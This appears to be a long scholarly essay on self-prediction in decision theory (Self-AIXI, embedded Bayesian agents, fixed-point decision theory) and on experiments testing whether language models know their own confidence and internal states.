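Self-AIXI estimates the reward it can expect from taking each available action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't search for the best later actions, so each choice improves on its predicted behaviour by only one step. But the self-model learns from these improved choices and predicts more of them, so the next choice starts from a better forecast of what the agent will do later. Over time, the self-model can come to predict the actions that longer planning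 would have found, even though the agent never did that planning.

Self-AIXI's self-model gives it a credence about its current choice, which Levi and Spohn would forbid, but it doesn't use that credence in choosing. The only self-predictions it uses are about later choices, which Levi allowed.

Suppose an agent cares only about the current round, and in each round it can turn right for a reward of 0.6, or turn left and then choose between rewards of 1 and 0. A planner turns left and takes the 1. Self-AIXI values turning left at q, its credence that it would then take the 1. If q is 0.9, it turns left. If q is 0.5, it turns right and never finds out that it would have taken the 1. Its self-model can become perfectly accurate about everything it does and still be wrong about what it would do after turning left.

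Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions, including that its self-model contains its own policy as a candidate. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the self-model. If the policy is missing, adding it changes the self-model's predictions, which may change the policy.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* solves this problem with reflective oracles, which may answer at random when a probability is exactly at the threshold. Wyeth and his co-authors prove that the policies computable with such an oracle include Self-AIXI's own policy and a mixture that can serve as its self-model. For every policy in the class, the mixture gives each sequence of actions at least c times the probability that the policy gives it, where c is a positive constant that depends only on the policy.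 The agent's evidence therefore can't rule out its true policy. By a classic theorem about Bayesian learning, its predictions of its own actions approach the truth with probability 1 along the history that actually unfolds. A second version of the result lets the environment use the same oracle, so it can contain other agents of this kind.

The paper's proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI is incomplete because it also needs a technical condition about courses of action the agent doesn't follow, and nobody had shown that this condition holds for any combination of policies and environments. The example of the agent that always turns right shows why those courses of action matter.

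### One model of the agent and its world

Self-AIXI learns about itself from its actions and about the environment from its observations, and it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines them. Its embedded Bayesian agent considers hypotheses about whole universes, each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent forms a weighted mixture ρ of these hypotheses and updates the weights after every action and every observation.

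We can split the mixture into two parts:

- ρ(next action | history) is the self-model;
- ρ(next observation | history and action) is the environment model.

The split doesn't make the beliefs independent, because an action changes the weights of the universes and therefore the agent's expectations about everything else. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The agent is 0.8 confident that the other player is an exact copy of it that will make the same move. If it isn't a copy, the other player's move is an independent coin flip. The agent's self-model gives each of the agent's moves a probability of 1/2.

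Given that the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Given that it defects, that probability is 0.1. The expected reward is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for cooperating and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself and the other player separate would give the other player's cooperation a probability of 1/2 whichever choice it made itself. It would defect, because it would expect 0.35 from cooperating and 0.65 from defecting.

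The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. A causal decision theorist would object that cooperating doesn't make the other player cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because current AI models also learn such conditional probabilities.

For these conditional probabilities to be defined, the agent must give every action some positive probability after every history, which the authors call a "grain of uncertainty". One way to ensure this is to include a universe in which everything happens at random. The requirement is close to Levi's weak thesis, since no option can be ruled out in advance, but it conflicts with the strong one. (Rabinowicz had suggested that an evidential decision theorist could accept even the strong thesis by treating conditional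 probabilities as basic.)

Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways for the agent to act on its model. It can find the policy with the highest expected reward in the environment model, ignoring its self-model while planning. Or it can plan one or more steps ahead and use the self-model to predict its actions after that, as Self-AIXI does. If it plans k steps ahead and the self-model learns to predict the actions it chooses, the next round of planning reaches about 2k steps ahead, and later rounds reach further.

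They also prove that if the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, the agent's predictions of both its actions and its observations approach the truth with probability 1. This assumption is stronger than it sounds because the true universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its initial weights. Different initial weights might therefore change the truth the agent has to learn, whereas a coin's bias doesn't depend on the initial beliefs of someone learning it. The researchers therefore construct classes of universes that include agents using those same classes to make predictions. One construction uses reflective oracles, and another uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor.

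In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent is only 1/2 confident that it will cooperate, though its calculation guarantees that it will, so its credence has a penalty of 0.25. If it plays repeatedly and keeps cooperating, its self-model should approach certainty, and the penalty should approach zero. But as it becomes more certain of cooperating, its opinion about what would happen if it defected depends more on unlikely universes that it hardly ever tests. The main convergence result about behaviour is therefore that each player ends up doing nearly the best it can by its own beliefs. Showing that the players' behaviour is also best given how similar they really are requires extra conditions.

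### Choosing a belief that makes itself true

In these agents, a prediction of the current choice accompanies the choice but doesn't produce it. Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others have explored what they call fixed-point decision theory, in which the agent chooses by settling on a prediction. This resembles David Velleman's view, which Liu and Price mention, that agents have "epistemic freedom" about their own actions.

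The agent begins with a function b instead of a set of credences. Given any probability distribution p, b(p) is the distribution the agent thinks would be correct if it believed p. For a single proposition, b is the agent's opinion about the response function. The agent must then meet two constraints:

- It settles on a distribution p with b(p) = p.
- Among the distributions that meet this condition, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

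Suppose a robot's motor responds to the robot's credence x that the motor will run. The motor stays off if x is at most 1/4 and runs if x is at least 3/4. In between, it runs with probability 2x − 1/2. The robot values running at 10 and not running at 4. If b describes the motor correctly, there are three fixed points:

| Credence that the motor will run | Expected utility | Expected Brier penalty |
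|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

The robot becomes certain that the motor will run, which makes it run. Credences of 0 and 1 would be equally accurate, so the robot chooses the one with higher utility. By the same rule, Bob should be certain that he will clear the chasm, and the newspaper whose bank forecast had fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 should publish 0.1. But the first constraint, that the forecast be a fixed point, takes priority over utility. Where the only fixed point was 0.25, the newspaper must publish 0.25, although a forecast of 0 would have made a run less likely.

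The first constraint can be satisfied in every case only if b is continuous. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses a different Bob, who takes whichever option he is predicted to take with probability below 1/2. If his options are going out and staying in, and he stays in when each has a predicted probability of exactly 1/2, then his choice, like S, has no fixed point. The essay compares such cases to the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

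A continuous b can fall steeply, say from 1 to 0 as Bob's credence that he will go out rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but it cannot jump, so it still has a fixed point. When the agent has credences in many propositions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point, as long as the set of possible distributions is closed and bounded in the right sense. Demski suggests thinking of continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. If the steep fall is symmetrical, Bob settles on a credence of 1/2 and then stays in, because b was wrong at that credence.

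### Why some fixed points are hard to learn

A robot that isn't told how its motor works has to learn b from experience. Demski imagines b as a weighted mixture of hypotheses, much like the traders in a logical inductor's market. A hypothesis gains weight when it pushes the agent's credence towards what then happens, and loses weight when it pushes the other way.

This works for attracting fixed points, where a nearby credence produces a probability even closer to the fixed point. At a credence of 0.9, the motor always runs, so hypotheses that push the credence up towards 1 gain weight. The fixed point at 1/2 is repelling. If the robot's credence is 0.51, the motor runs with probability 0.52. Adjusting the credence to 0.52 raises the probability to 0.54, and repeating the adjustment raises it to 0.58 and then 0.66. Anyone who knew the fixed point only approximately would see the evidence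 pull the robot away from it. At exactly 1/2 the evidence matches the credence, but then the hypothesis that identified the fixed point makes no correction, so it gains no weight.

The robot loses nothing here, because it doesn't want to be at 1/2. But a different motor could make the best fixed point repelling. Suppose it runs with probability

f(x) = x + x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The fixed points are again 0, 1/2 and 1. But if the robot is 0.99 confident, the motor runs only about 98 percent of the time, and if the robot lowers its credence to 0.98, the motor runs about 96 percent of the time. If the robot keeps following the evidence, its credence falls to 1/2, where its expected utility is 7 instead of 10.

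Even when a fixed point is attracting, an agent can learn it only if it gets near it. In the first motor example, the robot might give half its weight to the true hypothesis and half to a false one, on which the chance that the motor will run is always x/2. The average of the two has only one fixed point, at 0, since even at x = 1 it gives just 0.75. So the robot settles on 0, and the motor stays off. Under both hypotheses, that outcome is certain when x = 0, so the false one never loses any weight.

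This is another form of the problem of untried options. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's agent avoids it by testing any hypothesis that predicts a better outcome than the agent expects. But here a robot can't test a credence of 1 without holding a credence that it believes isn't a fixed point. Demski considered this approach one of the best remedies but had no specific proposal for combining it with fixed-point decision theory.

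### Accurate or merely untested?

| Agent | Credence about its current choice | When that credence is accurate | What it can stay wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levi's deliberator | none | not scored | the effects of options it doesn't take |
| Self-AIXI | a prediction that it doesn't use in choosing | in the long run, if the self-model covers its policy | what it would do in situations it avoids |
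| Embedded agent | a positive probability for every action | in the long run, if the true universe has positive weight | what would follow from actions it hardly ever takes |
| Fixed-point agent | the probability it settles on, which helps to bring the act about | at once, if b is right about that probability | which other beliefs would have come true |

Only the fixed-point agent can become certain of its choice by making it. Self-AIXI and the embedded agent become nearly certain of theirs by observing their own actions, as an outside observer would.

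A self-fulfilling credence is accurate. When the robot is certain that the motor will run, and it runs, the penalty is zero, whatever made the motor run. But the penalty is also zero for a robot that is certain the motor will stay off, even though the motor stays off because the robot gives some credence to a false hypothesis. We can tell the two robots apart only by scoring more propositions, such as the true proposition "the motor would run if I were certain that it would". The second robot has credence 0.75 in this proposition, so its penalty is 0.0625. The error is small, but the robot loses 6 units of utility every time because of it, and nothing it sees will ever correct the error.

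## What do experiments show about language models' knowledge of their own confidence?

The designers of Self-AIXI and the robot with the motor specified which numbers count as the agents' credences. Nobody has done this for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It generates text by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, but to check its answer they must first decide what the answer should match.

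### What would a model's credence be?

Researchers mostly measure a model's confidence in one of three ways, according to *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024). They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer, so a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs counts as about 95 percent confident. Or they can ask whether a claim is true and read off the probability of the token "True". Some researchers instead train a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates confidence from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer.

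Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but they doubt that the usual methods reveal them. A model's stated confidence is sampled at random, so the same model may say 75 percent in one run and 90 percent in the next. The spread of repeated answers depends on temperature, a setting the user can change. And a token probability is the probability of the next word, which isn't obviously the same as the probability that Fincher directed the film.

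Suppose a model's token probability for an answer is 0.6, but it states 90 percent confidence. If the model's credence is whatever confidence it states, it can hardly be wrong about its credence, and transparency is trivial. If its credence is the token probability, the model is either mistaken about its credence or misreporting it.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked, as Ramsey would have, for the number that best explains what a model does. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single hidden number from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the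 predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in responses. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially in strong models. This is some evidence for transparency, since these models' stated confidence fits their behavior. But a model could pass this test without any beliefs about its credences, just as a person can answer how likely rain is by thinking only about the weather. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's apparent beliefs change as it reasons, so a credence may belong to one run of a model rather than to the model in general.

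Other measurements agree less closely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. They recorded the token probability of each chosen answer, then showed the model its answer in a separate run and asked how confident it was. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer explained 58 percent of the variation in token confidence and 39 percent of the variation in stated confidence. The two explained portions were largely independent, so Kumaran and colleagues think each measure captures only part of something richer.

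If that is right, such a model may have no single number to be right about. Smolin and Wilder found that adding a second hidden number didn't improve their predictions, but they used different models and tasks. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats probe values as estimates, not direct observations of a unique credence. These values are seldom exactly coherent, although a modest adjustment usually makes them so.

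### Does confidence match accuracy?

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated without being transparent, that is, without matching the model's credences. If a model outputs 70 percent confidence for every answer and 70 percent of its answers are right, its stated confidence is calibrated, even if its token probabilities range from 0.5 to 0.99. Stated confidence can also match the credences exactly and be miscalibrated because the credences are far too high.

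In the optimistically titled *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models rate the probability that their own proposed answers were correct, a method called P(True). Later researchers disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide to accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same.

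Token probabilities often need correcting before they can be used as measures of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that the best correction for OpenAI's GPT-4o was to divide the scores used to compute its probabilities by 4.1, which brings the probabilities closer together. For example, a raw probability of 0.97, with 0.01 on each of the three other answers, becomes about 0.50. After this correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.046. The model's raw probabilities greatly overstated its accuracy, but they still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

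*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated probabilities with those of a probe trained on the model's activations to predict whether its answers were correct. Over 3,020 forecasts, the average calibration gap was 0.093 for the stated probabilities, which were too high above 0.5, and 0.044 for the probe. This shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the model had a better-calibrated opinion it failed to express, as the title suggests. Similarly, a doctor who can predict a patient's recovery from a blood test hasn't learned what the patient expects. The experiment didn't test transparency.

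None of these experiments tests self-respect. P(True) and the ratings that Kumaran and colleagues collected come closest, because the model has to judge an answer it has already given. But self-respect concerns what the model would believe supposing it has a particular credence, and giving an answer doesn't specify a credence. One could test self-respect by telling a model that its credence in some claim is 0.7 and asking how likely the claim is. The model should have no information about its track record, since by Roush's rule a bad record would be a good reason to say something other than 0.7.

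### Guessing when one doesn't know

A model's confidence seems to affect what it does. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o decline to answer, it declined 56.6 percent of the questions. Its earlier token confidence predicted which questions it declined far better than their difficulty did.

They also steered Gemma by changing its activations directly. Gemma declined to answer 66.5 percent of 500 questions when steered hardest towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent when steered hardest towards high confidence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steering may have changed Gemma's willingness to answer as well as its confidence. They found the steering direction by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to declining with questions on which its preference was weak.

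In another test, GPT-4o was told to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When the threshold was 46 percent, it declined about half the time even at a corrected token confidence of 80 percent. It may have misjudged its confidence, or judged it correctly and been more cautious than instructed. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't clearly support or count against transparency.

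The same problem affects a widely reported measure of how often models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, includes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including refusals and partial answers. In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort shared the lowest rate, 4 percent.

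Knowing more doesn't necessarily lower a model's rate of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79 percent, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, or roughly 57 percent of those it doesn't get right.

These differences are large, but they aren't differences in calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is 80 percent confident of its answer to every question should answer them all to get the best expected net score. It would then get 20 out of 100 wrong and decline none, for a hallucination rate of 100 percent. A model that declined everything would have a rate of zero, however little it knew about its own confidence. The rate is useful to someone who wants to avoid wrong answers, but it doesn't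 test transparency or self-respect, because it mixes a model's knowledge of its limits with its policy about when to answer.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider could?

Philosophers say that someone has privileged access to a fact about themselves if they can know it in a way that an outsider can't. A model can be right about itself without such access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a model seemed to know its own sampling temperature. But when asked to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and a different model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

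The standard test for this comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its output. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions about the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it was using information that wasn't in the records. It may have worked out internally how its answer would begin, which would explain why self-prediction failed when the answers were long. The models also had no advantage in predicting when hints or follow-up questions would sway them.

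Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that two models may differ too much for this comparison to be fair. They tested 21 open models without special training. They asked each model which of two sentences, differing in one grammatical feature, was better English, and compared its answer with the probabilities it gave to the sentences. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start.

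Neither this experiment nor a second one, on predicting the next word, found that models had an advantage in knowing their own probabilities. On the 294 pairs in the first experiment on which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. If the probability of a sentence is a kind of credence, these models were far from transparent. But that probability measures how likely the model is to write the sentence, and a model may know that a sentence is grammatical without being likely to write it.

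Later results are mixed:

- In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a Llama model learned to describe its own internal features from little data. With 0.8 percent of the training examples, it reached 71 to 89 percent of its final performance, depending on the measure. A Qwen model learning to describe the same features reached 24 to 66 percent of its own, lower, final performance.
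- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps to predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family that gave the same answer.
- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Each did no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

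The first two results could partly reflect similarities within a family of models, which is the problem that Song and colleagues tried to remove.

One experiment tested whether models could judge something close to the strength of their beliefs. Researchers gave models a fact they knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, along with text claiming that the capital was Rome. They measured how strongly each answer was represented inside the model, then showed the model examples and asked it to sort these strengths into three classes. The models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) then trained simple classifiers on the input representations of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These classifiers were right 48 to 57 percent of the time without any information about what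 the model did with the names. The models' success is therefore no evidence that they have privileged access to their own internal states.

However, a model could be transparent without privileged access if it learned its credences from its own behaviour, as people do on Lewis's account. In *Would this change your answer?*, training greatly improved both models' predictions of their own behaviour, though there was no sign of privileged access. But the models were predicting their answers, and a model could do that perfectly without knowing how confident it is in them.

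### Can a model notice a change in its own state?

Researchers can change a model's activations directly to ensure that a fact about them isn't available from the text. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025). To get a pattern representing a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations when he asked about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials and asked whether it noticed anything.

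A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the word and then named that word correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time under the best settings. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 words. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9 percent of injections in its usable responses and correctly named at most 13.9 percent. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Even this conclusion may be too generous in some cases, because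 in one of the better settings Qwen also claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1 70B often called this an injection, and when it could choose between "prompt", "injection" and "neither", it did little better than chance. This undermines the claim that the model recognises interference with its activations. The model may still have some access to its own state, just as someone with a fever may know that she feels hot without knowing whether she is ill or the room is warm. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

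A model's answers can also understate what it detects. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The probability of a correct "yes" was 0.3 percent. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect such changes raised this to 39.9 percent, while the probability of a false "yes" rose from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. The signal was much stronger in the later middle layers and faded just before the output. But in a Llama model, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. As with confidence, it is unclear whether to look for the model's opinion in its answer or in an earlier layer.

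In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues begin to trace how such reports arise. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the model where the concept was. Some of the model's components influenced whether it reported any change, and others influenced which place it named.

These experiments show that some models' reports depend on their internal states, which is necessary for a model to track its credences from the inside. But detecting the concept of dust is very different from knowing that one is 70 percent confident of something. A closer test of transparency would combine Lindsey's question with the steering that Kumaran and colleagues used. Researchers would change a model's confidence in an answer by a measured amount and check whether its stated confidence changed to match. The same experiment could test how a model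 treats a credence it has reason to distrust. Like the pilot who realises that she may be hypoxic, a model that detected the steering should report its new confidence correctly and then stop relying on it.
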